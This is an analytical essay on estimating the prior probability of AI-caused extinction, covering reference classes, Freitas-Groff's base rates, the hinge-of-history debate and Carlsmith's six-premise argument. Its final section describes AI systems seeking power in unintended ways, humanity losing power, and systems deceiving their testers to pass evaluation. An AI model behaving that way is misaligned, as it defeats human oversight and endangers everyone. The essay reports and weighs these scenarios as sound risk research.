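A base rate for AI extinction requires a reference class, which is the set of past cases to count. Every event belongs to many such sets, and their base rates can differ enormously, which philosophers call the reference class problem. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes Hans Reichenbach's 1949 statement of it, that a single event "may be incorporated in many reference classes, from which different probabilities will result".

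Suppose an insurer wants to estimate a driver's chance of crashing this year. The driver is 19, lives in a small town and owns an old hatchback. Perhaps 2% of the town's drivers crash each year, along with 8% of 19-year-olds and 4% of people who own that model. All three figures are correct, and the data don't show which one to use. The insurer could count only 19-year-olds in that town with that car, but there may be just four of them. A narrower class has members more like the driver, but fewer of them to count.

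Insurers can manage the reference class problem because they cover thousands of people and can check their predictions against actual claims. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. Human extinction is an individual case, and if it happened, nobody would be left to check the prediction.

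*A Unifying Perspective* goes further and argues that the reference class problem is not really a problem, because people construct probabilities and there is no reason to expect each event to have a single true one. Even if that settles the metaphysical question, a forecaster still has to decide which cases to count, and for AI extinction the possible reference classes give very different priors. AI is an invention, and no invention has killed everyone. But AI might also become a newcomer more capable than the species already here, and when humans were the newcomers, many large animals died out. The Indian prince who refused to believe in ice chose the wrong reference class when he judged a Russian winter by warm days.

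### Freitas-Groff's priors for extinction by 2070

Zach Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) was, as far as he knew, the first attempt to collect base rates for this question. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI) that surpasses people. He calls the work rough and non-academic. His prior for human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which reference classes he used and how he combined them. The odds at the top of that range are 2,000 times the odds at the bottom, a difference of 11 bits. These figures leave out other existential catastrophes, such as a permanent loss of human control.

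The table shows his results for a fifty-year period. Each class contained several estimates, so he summarised it with two kinds of weighted average.

| Reference class | What he counted | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | Share of other species that die out | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Known extinction threats | Estimated risk from asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war and others | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
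| Earlier threatening inventions | Extinctions so far (none), with a statistical correction | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| AI incidents | Deaths so far, extrapolated to 8 billion | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Product defects | Faults in cars, drugs and meat | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| All classes, weighted | | 3.75% | 0.03% |

Freitas-Groff gave the most weight to newly capable species. About half of all species of megafauna (large animals such as mammoths) died out soon after humans reached them, as did 67% of the genera, the broader groups that contain species. But humans may be unusual. As far as he knows, the other seven species of great ape have caused no extinctions. Averaging over all eight reduces the 50% to 6.25%, and averaging over about 450 primate species reduces it to 0.11%. He also included invasive species. Each predatory mammal that people introduced to an island raised a bird species' chance of extinction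 by about 0.6 percentage points.

He then had to convert thousands of years of human history into fifty years of AI. He gave half the weight to the assumption that AI would change the world no faster than a biological species does, which reduces the human-based figures to zero. He gave the other half to the assumption that the amount of computation is what matters, in which case AI would match all of humanity's past thinking within the fifty years, so the figures stay unchanged.

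People who fear AI already rely on this comparison. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for instance, observes that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Freitas-Groff adds that most arguments for AI risk are about intelligence in general, so they should also hold for intelligent animals, where we can check them. One objection is that humans killed other species through hunting and disease, which may have no counterpart in AI. He replies that both are ways for a species to expand without regard for its neighbours. The fact that people design AI suggests his figures are too high, but on balance he leans towards thinking they are too low, because absolute intelligence may matter as well as relative intelligence, especially if AI can improve itself.

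Using a share of species as a probability for one species has another difficulty. The animals that died out were mostly large and slow to breed, while there are 8 billion humans, living on every continent. But humanity's closest relatives, such as the Neanderthals, are all extinct, though researchers dispute how much *Homo sapiens* contributed.

Freitas-Groff gave the next largest weight to known extinction threats. The highest figure in this class is for bioterrorism, at about 1 in 90,000 per year. Researchers got it by fitting a curve to the death tolls of past attacks and extending it to 8 billion deaths. Freitas-Groff uses this class because the case for AI risk consists largely of arguments, so he compares AI with other things that people have argued could end humanity. Killing everyone is also difficult, whatever the cause. But an AI with its own goals might pursue survivors, unlike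 an asteroid. He therefore expects the class to give too low a figure, though he says it might be too high, since scientists have examined these threats much more thoroughly than AI.

He puts little trust in the record of AI incidents. By his count, AI systems had been involved in at most a few dozen deadly incidents, and possibly fewer than ten. He fitted several standard statistical curves to estimate the annual chance of 8 billion deaths, but none passed a test of fit. The normal curve gave a chance of zero, while one Pareto curve, which allows for rare enormous events, gave about 1 in 10,000. No one can tell from the data which curve is right, because the two differ only for disasters far larger than any in the record. Future systems will also be more powerful than those involved in these incidents.

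The figures for product defects vary even more. Manufacturers recall 58.5% of car models within fifty years of production, regulators or drug companies withdraw 1.35% of new drugs over safety, and the chance of dying from a defect in a given piece of meat is about 1 in 5 billion. Which of these best resembles an AI system that kills everyone depends on how serious a defect has to be to count. Recall rates also rise when a society becomes more careful, so a high rate may be a sign of safety. Freitas-Groff includes the class mainly because the data exist and other people might find it more natural than he does.

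He also estimated that AI would come to control 5% to 60% of humanity's current resources, a range far above his figures for extinction. He counts governments and companies as a kind of superhuman intelligence, and they already control a large share of what individuals could otherwise use. His estimate for AI includes futures in which it runs most of the economy and people do well.

### Estimates from a record with no extinctions

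No earlier invention has wiped out humanity, so the base rate in that reference class is 0%. But no evidence could raise a prior of 0%, and the record doesn't justify one, just as three flights without a crash don't show that planes never crash.

Statisticians deal with this by treating the true rate as unknown and spreading their belief over all the values it might have. A common choice is the Beta distribution, which has two parameters, *a* and *b*. If *s* disasters occur in *n* trials, the average estimate of the rate becomes

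(*a* + *s*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*)

Freitas-Groff sets both parameters to 0.5, a standard choice called the Jeffreys prior. With no extinctions, *s* is 0 and the estimate is 0.5/(*n* + 1), as if half an extinction had occurred in *n* + 1 inventions. The estimate is 4.5% after ten inventions without an extinction, and 0.5% after 100.

The result therefore depends on how many inventions one counts. Freitas-Groff picked from a timeline of historic inventions those for which he could construct a story ending in something like extinction. Counting 81 separate inventions gave his lowest fifty-year estimate, 0.61%. Grouping them into nine distinct categories raised the estimate to 5%. He also worked out how many past inventions would have seemed dangerous if people had worried about them at the rate they worry about new technologies today. That came to about seven and gave 6.3%. The highest estimate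 is about ten times the lowest, although all three draw on the same history.

The starting assumption matters too. With no inventions counted, the formula gives 50%, meaning a threatening invention is as likely as not to kill everyone. Freitas-Groff thinks this makes the results too high, and suggests treating them as something like an upper bound. If we instead start from an average of 1%, using a Beta(0.5, 49.5) distribution, ten harmless inventions lower the estimate to 0.83%, and 100 lower it to 0.33%. After 1,000 inventions, both starting points give nearly the same estimate, about 0.05%, but nobody can name 1,000 inventions that might plausibly have ended humanity.

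Adding toasters and bicycles to the list lowers the estimate without adding evidence, because we already knew that neither would cause human extinction. The formula assumes that each trial had the same unknown chance of causing extinction.

Even a list of truly threatening inventions is weak evidence when it is short. If each of the nine categories had carried a 40% chance of extinction, humanity would still have survived all nine about 1% of the time. Anyone alive to count extinctions will also find zero, however high the risk was. Philosophers disagree about how much this selection effect should weaken the inference, but the record cannot be as reassuring as nine safe test flights would be to someone on the ground, who would have survived to see a crash.

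### Doubt between reference classes

A forecaster who cannot choose between two classes can give each a weight and average them. Suppose someone is 80% confident that the right class is one with a rate of 0.01%, and gives the other 20% to a class with a rate of 5%. The prior is

0.8 × 0.01% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.008%

or about 1%. Nearly all of it comes from the class this person thinks is probably wrong. A prior of 0.01% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1,100 to reach 10%, but a prior of 1% needs only about 11. So a person who is fairly sure that AI is just another invention, and has some doubt about it, needs about a hundredth as much evidence as a person who has no doubt.

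Even a very small doubt about which reference class applies can change the prior. Giving the 5% class a weight of 0.2% doubles the prior from 0.01% to 0.02%. Anyone who holds a prior of 1 in 10,000 must therefore be almost certain that every class with a rate of several per cent is irrelevant, and it is hard to see what could justify that much certainty.

Evidence about which class is right can't raise the estimate above the highest base rate among the classes considered. If the forecaster in this example became certain that the 5% class was the right one, the estimate would rise from 1% to 5%. Raising it to 10% would take evidence that AI is more dangerous than a typical member of that class.

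The prior also depends on the kind of average used. The arithmetic means in Freitas-Groff's table combine to 3.75%, more than a hundred times the 0.03% from the geometric means. A geometric mean multiplies the odds together and takes a root, so a single figure very close to zero lowers it sharply. A zero would make the whole mean zero, so he replaces zeros with the next lowest figure. In the 80/20 example, a weighted geometric mean gives 0.035% instead of 1%.

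The arithmetic mean is the right one for doubt between classes. If there is a 20% chance that the true rate is 5%, that adds one percentage point to the estimate, however low the rates in the other classes are. Some people defend the geometric mean for combining forecasts from different people, because it stops one alarmist from dominating the result, and Freitas-Groff borrows it from that literature. The arithmetic mean doesn't prevent this. Someone who proposes a class with a rate of 67% and persuades a forecaster to give it a weight of just 1% adds 0.67 percentage points, more than the superforecasters' entire estimate of 0.38%. Forecasters therefore need to defend their weights as carefully as their rates.

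### Choosing a class for the answer it gives

Freitas-Groff discusses a complaint known as "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps proposing the class that suits it and the argument gets no closer to being settled. The two sides of the AI debate do start from different classes. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports a 2023 study of 22 people who disagreed strongly about the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The study defined this as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The median sceptic put the chance at 0.12% and the median concerned participant at 20%. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species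 has often driven less intelligent ones to extinction.

A sceptic can get the lowest figure by counting past human extinctions. *Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI* repeats the critics' point that the base rate is zero, but adds that this is only mild comfort because the past is a limited guide to the future. Applying that rate to AI assumes that AI belongs with the other years and dangers humanity has survived. That assumption is what is in dispute, so the figure isn't neutral, even though it looks like a simple count.

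Another low figure comes from failed predictions of doom. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) places fear of AI in a long line of expected technological apocalypses, and suggests that their number and the similar way they spread point to a common pattern. It grants that the reasoning behind each prediction needs to be evaluated separately. A cruder version of the argument is that people once panicked about coffee, coffee was fine, and so AI will be fine. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks a single case like this shows little more than that a prediction can be wrong. He suggests that people who cite it may really be trying to bring to mind a long list of other panics.

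A list of failed warnings is better evidence than one case, but only if its compiler also looked for warnings that came true, such as those about asbestos and leaded petrol. Anyone able to check a warning of human extinction will also find that it was false. A high rate of false alarms mainly shows that alarms, like detailed stories of doom, have a likelihood ratio close to 1, which is no reason to lower the prior.

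People who want a high figure can point to the megafauna, the only one of Freitas-Groff's classes that puts the probability of extinction in the middle or upper double digits. Using the unadjusted 67% means counting genera instead of species, ignoring the seven other great apes, and leaving out most of the animals that humans have lived alongside without exterminating. Humans wiped out 62% to 80% of the megafauna in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, but only 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia. Someone who thinks AI will arrive suddenly has some reason to prefer the higher range, but needs evidence from outside the fossil record to support that assumption about AI.

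A reader can check either side's reference class by identifying the rule used to choose it and applying that rule to every case it covers. "A more intelligent species arrives" covers chimpanzees as well as humans. Freitas-Groff cites the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's remark that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but never controlled their fate. "A technology that frightened people at the time" covers nuclear weapons, which have existed for about eighty years and could still cause a catastrophe.

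Freitas-Groff accepts that there is a lot of room to argue over which reference class to use, but he still thinks the exercise is useful. Some classes are more plausible than others, and comparing them shows which one a person must rely on to defend a given estimate. He thinks estimates in the single digits or low double digits of percent fit the historical classes comfortably, while anything much higher requires a very particular selection of classes. He also points out that forecasters who start from a base rate and then adjust it have done well on questions whose answers later became known, though those questions mostly had better reference classes than AI extinction does.

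### Counting the same mechanism twice

The reason for choosing a reference class is often itself evidence about the event, and a forecaster who then updates on it counts it twice. In the earlier example of an old car, a frayed timing belt had a likelihood ratio of 40 and raised the chance of a breakdown to 17%. The driver could instead have looked up the breakdown rate for old cars with frayed belts and found 17% directly. If the driver starts from that 17% and multiplies the odds by 40 because of the belt, the result is an incorrect 89%.

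The same error is easy to make with AI. Suppose someone starts with a prior of 0.005%, based on the known extinction threats, and then hears the argument that machines more intelligent than people would take over the resources people need. Because of this argument, they decide that newly capable species are a better comparison and adopt a prior of 6.7%, which raises their estimate by a factor of about 1,300. If they then give the same argument a likelihood ratio of 10, their estimate rises to 42%, although they have learned nothing new.

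A forecaster can legitimately either keep the class of known threats and decide how large a likelihood ratio the argument deserves, or switch to the class of newly capable species and give the argument no further ratio. After the switch, only evidence that distinguishes AI from a typical newly capable species still counts. For example, people train AI systems and can test them before release, which lowers the estimate. The speed of computers is not a reason to raise it, because Freitas-Groff's fifty-year figures already allow for speed. He gave half the weight to the assumption that AI would match all of humanity's past thinking within those fifty years.

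Sceptics can make the same mistake in the other direction. A sceptic may group AI with earlier inventions because people control the things they make, and so start from 3.9%. Dividing the odds by 10 because people will control AI then gives 0.4%, but this counts control twice, since it was already the reason for choosing the class.

Reference classes can also overlap. Freitas-Groff lists synthetic biology and nanotechnology as known threats, but they could equally well be listed as threatening inventions. He gives less weight to estimates that largely repeat one another, using his judgement to decide how much less.

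### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to every class

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that extinction from AI has no reference class because it is "an event like no other". They accept that this is a matter of degree, since no event has a single correct class. In their view, a base rate is useful to the extent that the process behind the past cases resembles the process behind the new one. The resemblance is very close for coin tosses. Estimates of car accidents might vary by 20% depending on the data, which is good enough for an insurer. Political events are harder to classify. A forecaster could treat a Greek exit from the euro as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor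 consider AI extinction a much harder case still. They write that animal extinctions and deadly accidents provide no information about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Researchers can estimate the probability of other unprecedented disasters without a direct base rate if they have a good theory. No one has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and physicists can use data from nuclear tests to work out how much dust would ruin the world's harvests. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory for AI, because the unknowns concern technical progress and government, not physics. That leaves a forecaster's judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, even the AI experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them put the probability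 of extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more.

They also argue that a track record cannot show whose judgement to trust. They imagine two forecasters who answer questions about events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Under a common scoring rule, the better forecaster would need to answer about 100 million questions to have a 95% chance of coming out ahead. But the number is so large because nearly all the questions concern ordinary events, on which the two agree. If they answered only questions about one-in-a-million events, 300 of them would probably pass with no event occurring. That record would be about 20 times more probable if the better forecaster's probabilities were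 right than if the other's were. The harder problem is that skill at forecasting rare events in general might not carry over to AI, which is again the reference class problem.

A reader of the essay adds in its support that estimates of asteroid risk usually leave out possible efforts to deflect the asteroid, which gives a clear baseline. AI has no such baseline, because companies work on controlling their systems as part of making a product people will buy. An estimate of the probability of AI extinction therefore depends on how much effort the forecaster assumes people will put into preventing it, and forecasters seldom state that assumption.

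Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can justify a precise figure, but the reference classes still provide some evidence. The extinction of the megafauna has some bearing on what happens to other species once a much more capable one exists, though it cannot show whether anyone will build superintelligent AI. If usefulness is a matter of degree, a distant class should produce a wide range of estimates, and Freitas-Groff's range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 is very wide. It still gives some reason to doubt estimates as low as one in a billion or as high as 90%.

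It is also hard to avoid using numbers. When the chair of the US Federal Trade Commission called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%, Narayanan and Kapoor commented that this was about a thousand times too high for an optimist, which implies a limit of about 0.015%. They also write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. This is a claim about the same probability, and it has no better reference class than the claims they criticise.

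Having no reference class leaves the prior uncertain, but it does not make it low. Another reader of AI as Normal Technology, who puts the risk at perhaps 1 in 10,000, borrows an example about aliens. Suppose people received very reliable but vague information that aliens would arrive in 20 years. They would have good reason to worry, even though no past case would tell them what to expect. The example supports the point about priors even though it assumes reliable information that the aliens are coming, while the dispute over AI is partly about whether AI that surpasses people is coming.

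Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with what governments may do. They hold that a state should not limit people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so anyone who wants to restrict AI has to justify the risk estimate behind the proposal. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. A third reader asked why the policies should not also have to help if the risk is high. The lack of a reference class gives no reason to prefer either test. Only the principle about freedom supports the first, and someone could accept that principle while believing that the risk is 10%.

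## The dispute over whether this is the most influential time in history

A person can arrive at a very low prior without counting past events, by asking how likely they are to live at a special time. The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of the effective altruism movement, used this reasoning to argue that the present is probably not the most influential time in history. Toby Ord replied that the argument depends mostly on the prior, and agreed that if the prior were right, the evidence probably could not overcome it. MacAskill had expected people to dispute his view of the evidence instead. Both men accept Bayes' rule and disagree almost entirely about the prior.

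The question bears on AI because of a scenario that MacAskill associates with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which machines become more intelligent than people and the outcome determines the rest of history. If that happens this century and civilisation then lasts for a very long time, no other century could matter as much. MacAskill infers that anyone who can't believe they live at the most influential time must also doubt the scenario.

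### MacAskill's 1/n prior

MacAskill (2019), in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, measures a time's influence by how much good an altruist concerned with the long-run future could do by spending resources then rather than investing them for later. If civilisation lasts *n* centuries, his prior that ours is the most influential is 1/*n*. This follows from the self-sampling assumption, the principle that people should reason as if they were picked at random from everyone who ever lives. With *n* = 1,000, the prior is 0.1%, or odds of 1 to 999. Raising it to 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 111.

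MacAskill used a much larger *n*. He took a trillion years as an early date for the end of star formation and gave civilisation a 0.01% chance of lasting that long, which gives an expected total of a million centuries. Counting only the first tenth of them gives a prior of 1 in 100,000, and raising that to 10% takes a ratio of about 11,000. He says that a randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance has a ratio of about 3, and that 100 counts as "decisive". The case for a special century consists of informal arguments about the future that few outsiders have examined closely, and he doesn't see why it should count as stronger evidence than the trial.

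He also estimates the ratio directly. If this were the most influential century, it would almost certainly look like it. But people at the birth of Christianity, during the Reformation or in the world wars might have had equally good evidence that their own times were the most influential. If one in a hundred less influential centuries also looks this way, the ratio is 100. That raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 to only 1 in 1,000, though it would raise the 0.1% prior to 9%. Whether the evidence is nearly sufficient or far too weak therefore depends on how long civilisation will last, which nobody knows.

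MacAskill adds that the claim is "fishy" as well as improbable. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is astronomically unlikely, yet we believe it when we see one. If the cards come out in perfect sequence, we suspect that nobody shuffled them. Likewise, someone who concludes that they live at the hinge of history should suspect their reasoning, because nearby events seem large and people who want more action on extinction risk have a motive to find the risk high. This is a good point, but it concerns the denominator of the likelihood ratio and would apply whatever the prior was.

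*Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (MacAskill 2020), a later version of the argument, counts people instead of centuries. An altruist wants to know who could make the best use of money, and although a crowded century may be more eventful, each person in it has a smaller share of the influence. The claim is then that we are among the million most influential people who will ever live. If there are a hundred trillion people to come, the prior is 1 in 100 million, and raising it to 10% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 11 million. If humanity settles even a small part of the galaxy, the prior falls to one in a million trillion.

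MacAskill acknowledges two substantial pieces of evidence that our time is unusually influential. First, humanity still lives on one planet, where a single disaster could reach everyone and one person can communicate with almost anyone. Second, the economy is growing too fast to continue for long. After 10,000 years of 2% annual growth, it would have to produce 10^19 times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the most influential century falls within a 10,000-year period of fast growth. If each of the 100 centuries in that period is equally likely, ours has a 0.1% chance, a hundred times the prior of 1 in 100,000. MacAskill accepts an update about this large, and in 2019 he put his posterior at between 0.1% and 1%. But he thinks fast growth and living on a single planet would favour the next few centuries about as much as this one.

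### Ord's prior that falls over time

In the comments on the 2019 essay, Ord objects to giving every century the same chance of being the most influential. Some events, such as human extinction or one set of values gaining permanent control, can happen only once, so they are more likely to happen in a given early century than in a given later one. If such an event has a 1% chance of happening in each century that begins without it, the chance that it happens in the first century is 1%, but the chance that it happens in the hundredth is only 0.37%.

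Nobody knows the true chance per century, so Ord uses Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely. After *n* centuries without the event, the chance that it comes in the next one is 1/(*n* + 2). At the start of history, the chance that it first comes in century *n* is 1/*n* (the chance of reaching that century without it) times 1/(*n* + 1), or roughly 1/*n*². Ord offers this form as an illustration, and his main claim is only that the prior should decline.

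*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, which gives the next century a chance of 1 in 2,002. Ord prefers to measure history in lives. By his figures, about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so the coming century counts as about a twentieth of history and its chance rises to 5%. With the Jeffreys prior, which he prefers, the chance is 2.5%.

| Prior | Probability | Ratio needed to reach 10% |
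|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, 1,000 centuries | 0.1% | 111 |
| MacAskill, 100,000 centuries | 0.001% | about 11,000 |
| MacAskill, top million of 100 trillion people | 0.000001% | about 11 million |
| Ord, counting centuries | 0.05% | 222 |
| Ord, counting people, Jeffreys prior | 2.5% | 4.3 |
| Ord, counting people | 5% | 2.1 |

The declining shape of Ord's prior explains less of its difference from MacAskill's than one might expect. Counted in centuries, Ord's prior is 1 in 2,000, which is 50 times MacAskill's 1 in 100,000 but lower than 1/*n* with *n* = 1,000. Counting people instead of centuries multiplies Ord's prior by another hundred.

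MacAskill answered that Ord had changed the question. Ord's figure is for a decisive event this century, whereas MacAskill was asking who is the most influential. Laplace's rule gives absurd results when applied to other superlatives. The first person ever born would have to put 50% on being the strongest person in history, even knowing that billions would follow. If there were only ever three people, their chances would add up to 75%, although one of them must be the strongest. The result also depends on whether the count starts from the first humans, the first mammals or the industrial revolution.

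Ord replied that he would use the rule where an early event rules out later ones, as extinction does, or where nobody knows how many people there will be, but not for strength. That seems right, and it answers the example of the strongest person. But when time is counted in centuries, his prior gave humanity only a 1 in 2,001 chance of getting this far without the event, and he conceded that this "reflects poorly on the prior".

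The concession also weakens another of Ord's arguments. He had said that anyone unsure which prior to use should mix them, and that even a modest weight on his would give a substantial result. MacAskill pointed out that the uneventful past should already have shifted the weights. Suppose a person starts with equal weight on Ord's prior, counting people, and on a rival under which the event almost never comes early. The uneventful past had roughly a 1 in 20 chance under Ord's prior but was nearly certain under the rival. The weight on Ord's prior therefore falls from 50% to about 5%, and the chance of the event this century to about 0.24%. Raising that chance to 10% takes a ratio of about 47, which is demanding but far below 11 million. Ord agreed that mixing the priors like this would reduce or even remove the effect he had described.

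### Shlegeris on how early we live

In *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2020) argues that MacAskill is surprised by the wrong thing. If humanity has a vast future, everyone alive today is among its very first members, which is already extremely improbable for a random person, and living in the most influential century adds little to that improbability. If about 10% of all the people so far are alive now, living in that century is only ten times as surprising as being among the first 100 billion people. It is also reasonable to expect early people to matter, since a small population on one planet is easier to wipe out than settlements spread across galaxies. Someone who can't accept being so early should doubt that the future is long, or wonder whether they live in a simulation, but neither doubt implies that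 early people have little influence.

In *The outside-view argument (in response to your first argument)*, MacAskill answered that earliness should be treated as evidence and not included in the prior. A commenter called Lukas then showed that the result is the same either way. Suppose 10^100 people will ever live. A random person has a 1 in 10^90 chance of being among the 10 billion most influential, and a 1 in 10^89 chance of being early, meaning among the first 100 billion. When Bayes' rule is applied, the total population cancels out, and the chance that an early person is one of the most influential equals the share of the most influential people who live early, divided by 10. If half of the most influential people live early, the chance is 5%, and if only 1% of them do, it is 0.1%.

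MacAskill called this "exactly right". He described earliness as an enormous update, though a smaller one than Ord's prior implies. He thought Ord's prior gave too much weight to early people, and he would count the experiences of all conscious beings, not only humans, which makes us less early. It struck him that earliness supports the claim far more than any argument about AI does. But evidence this strong is easy to get. A person's place in history, like a stranger's name, is almost impossible to guess in advance but easy to learn. Another commenter remarked that neutrinos outnumber people by an even larger factor, and that nobody has to explain why they are not a neutrino before thinking about AI.

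### Mogensen on survival and averages

In *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen objects that the claim MacAskill chose to test assumes humanity will have an astronomical number of descendants. Derek Parfit, the philosopher who wrote of the "hinge of history", meant a time when humanity's survival was in doubt. If we knew that MacAskill's version was true, we could stop worrying about extinction this century, because that version assumes that humanity survives.

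One could repair the claim by saying only that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical. But then *n* is uncertain, and the correct prior is the average of 1/*n*, not 1 divided by the average *n*. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this century is the last and a 90% chance that a million centuries remain, counting this one. The average *n* is about 900,000, which suggests a prior of 1 in 900,000, but the average of 1/*n* is about 10%. Nearly all of that 10% comes from the possibility that this century is the last, in which case it is the most influential one left because it is the only one. Mogensen does the calculation with people instead of centuries and finds that, if we compare ourselves only with people alive now or later, a 10% chance that the present generation is the last raises MacAskill's prior of one in a million trillion by at least thirteen orders of magnitude.

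MacAskill can keep his narrower claim. In March 2020 he had already added a note to the 2019 essay saying he meant the most influential century *and* an enormous future. But he told Shlegeris that the argument has no implications for the size of this century's extinction risk, so it can't support a low prior for AI extinction.

Oddly, a moderate view of AI needs more evidence under the 1/*n* prior than an extreme one. Someone who gives the Bostrom–Yudkowsky scenario a 20% chance, with an even chance that humanity survives it and has a vast future, gives MacAskill's claim a probability of 10% and supposedly needs extraordinary evidence. Someone certain that AI will kill everyone this century gives the claim a probability of zero, so they have nothing to justify under this prior.

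MacAskill's second argument, which doesn't rely on the prior, is that people's influence has grown with their knowledge and will probably keep growing. An educated European in 1600, who believed that witches could summon storms, would have done better to leave money to us. Mogensen replies that the trend concerns only the good people can do by spending directly. If the good they can do by investing has grown equally fast, the trend gives no reason to save. MacAskill is surely right that later people will know more, but that knowledge would come too late if extinction happened first.

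### What a neutral-looking prior leaves out

The 1/*n* rule is correct for a person who knows nothing about when they live. Everyone knows something about that, and most of the extraordinary improbability disappears once we account for what we know about our place in history. MacAskill's doubts about informal arguments and his warning about bias still justify demanding good evidence, but not a ratio of 11 million.

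The rule treats every case alike, so its result depends on what counts as a case. About one in 20 of all past and present people are alive now, while our century is only one in 2,000 of the centuries so far. These proportions differ by a factor of a hundred, though neither way of counting favours our own time. The result depends just as much on which claim is tested. A commenter on MacAskill's exchange with Shlegeris observed that a far-reaching hypothesis has many implications, and that a critic can pick the one with the lowest prior. For example, "We are among the million most influential people ever" sounds far less likely than "a decisive event will happen this century", though the Bostrom–Yudkowsky scenario may imply both.

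In *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020), MacAskill separates the claim that one short period settles most of the future from the claim that this period is now. The 1/*n* prior applies only to the second claim, and evidence about when powerful AI will arrive can change its probability a great deal. In 2025 MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation he co-founded, that such evidence had become much stronger. He said the next five to ten years were unusual because investment in AI was growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. This evidence distinguishes the present from later centuries, which he had found the argument from economic growth did not do. He also said that people who reasoned from the details of particular trends had predicted COVID, solar power and AI better than people who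 expected broad trends to continue, though he had checked this only informally. He acknowledged that superforecasters did not share his new views.

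## How far a theoretical argument can raise a low probability

Much of the case for expecting AI to cause human extinction consists of arguments, which only draw out what follows from things a person already believes. A perfect reasoner would learn nothing from them, but real people miss most of what their beliefs imply, so discovering that a good argument exists gives them new evidence.

The strength of a persuasive argument as evidence is a likelihood ratio, the chance that such an argument would exist if AI will cause extinction divided by the chance that it would exist if AI won't. Suppose people would have found one in 80% of the worlds where AI will cause extinction and in 10% of the worlds where it won't. The ratio is then 8, which raises the superforecasters' estimate from 0.38% to 3%. Even if people would have found one in every world where AI will cause extinction, the ratio would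 be only 10 and the estimate 3.7%.

The 10% is a guess, and a better figure would be hard to get. The more that clever people search for reasons to fear AI, the more likely they are to find a persuasive one, whether or not it is right. But critics have also searched for mistakes in the argument, and their failure to find a fatal one is some evidence for it if they would probably have found any that existed. Wrong mathematical proofs so rarely pass a computer check that the likelihood ratio for a proof that passes is enormous. Nobody can run a check like that on an argument about machines that don't yet exist, but a reader can at least examine its premises one at a time.

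### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the argument for AI catastrophe as six premises and gave each a probability. He uses "existential catastrophe" to mean, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. People could survive such an event, so his figures are not estimates of the probability of extinction.

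The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS ("advanced, planning, strategically aware") systems. These are AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and have a reasonably accurate model of what they could do with power over people.

Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, later paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to ask superforecasters how likely the same premises were. Carlsmith reports their median answers from May 2023 in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Each probability in the table assumes the premises above it are true, and all the probabilities cover the period up to 2070.

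| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
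| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | about 5% | about 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | about 5% | 1% |

Carlsmith gives the second premise a probability of 80% because planning seems useful for so many tasks, though he allows that collections of narrow systems might perform them instead. For the third premise, he points out that developers select systems whose measured behaviour is good, but don't directly control or understand the objectives that result. However, training hard against visible power-seeking might do much to prevent it, and tests should expose many bad systems unless the systems deceive their testers.

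He gives the fourth premise 65% because he is pessimistic about careless developers and international cooperation, but hopes smaller failures would come first and serve as warnings. He gives the fifth only 40%, because a trillion dollars in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the defeat of humanity. He admits he hasn't thought much about the sixth.

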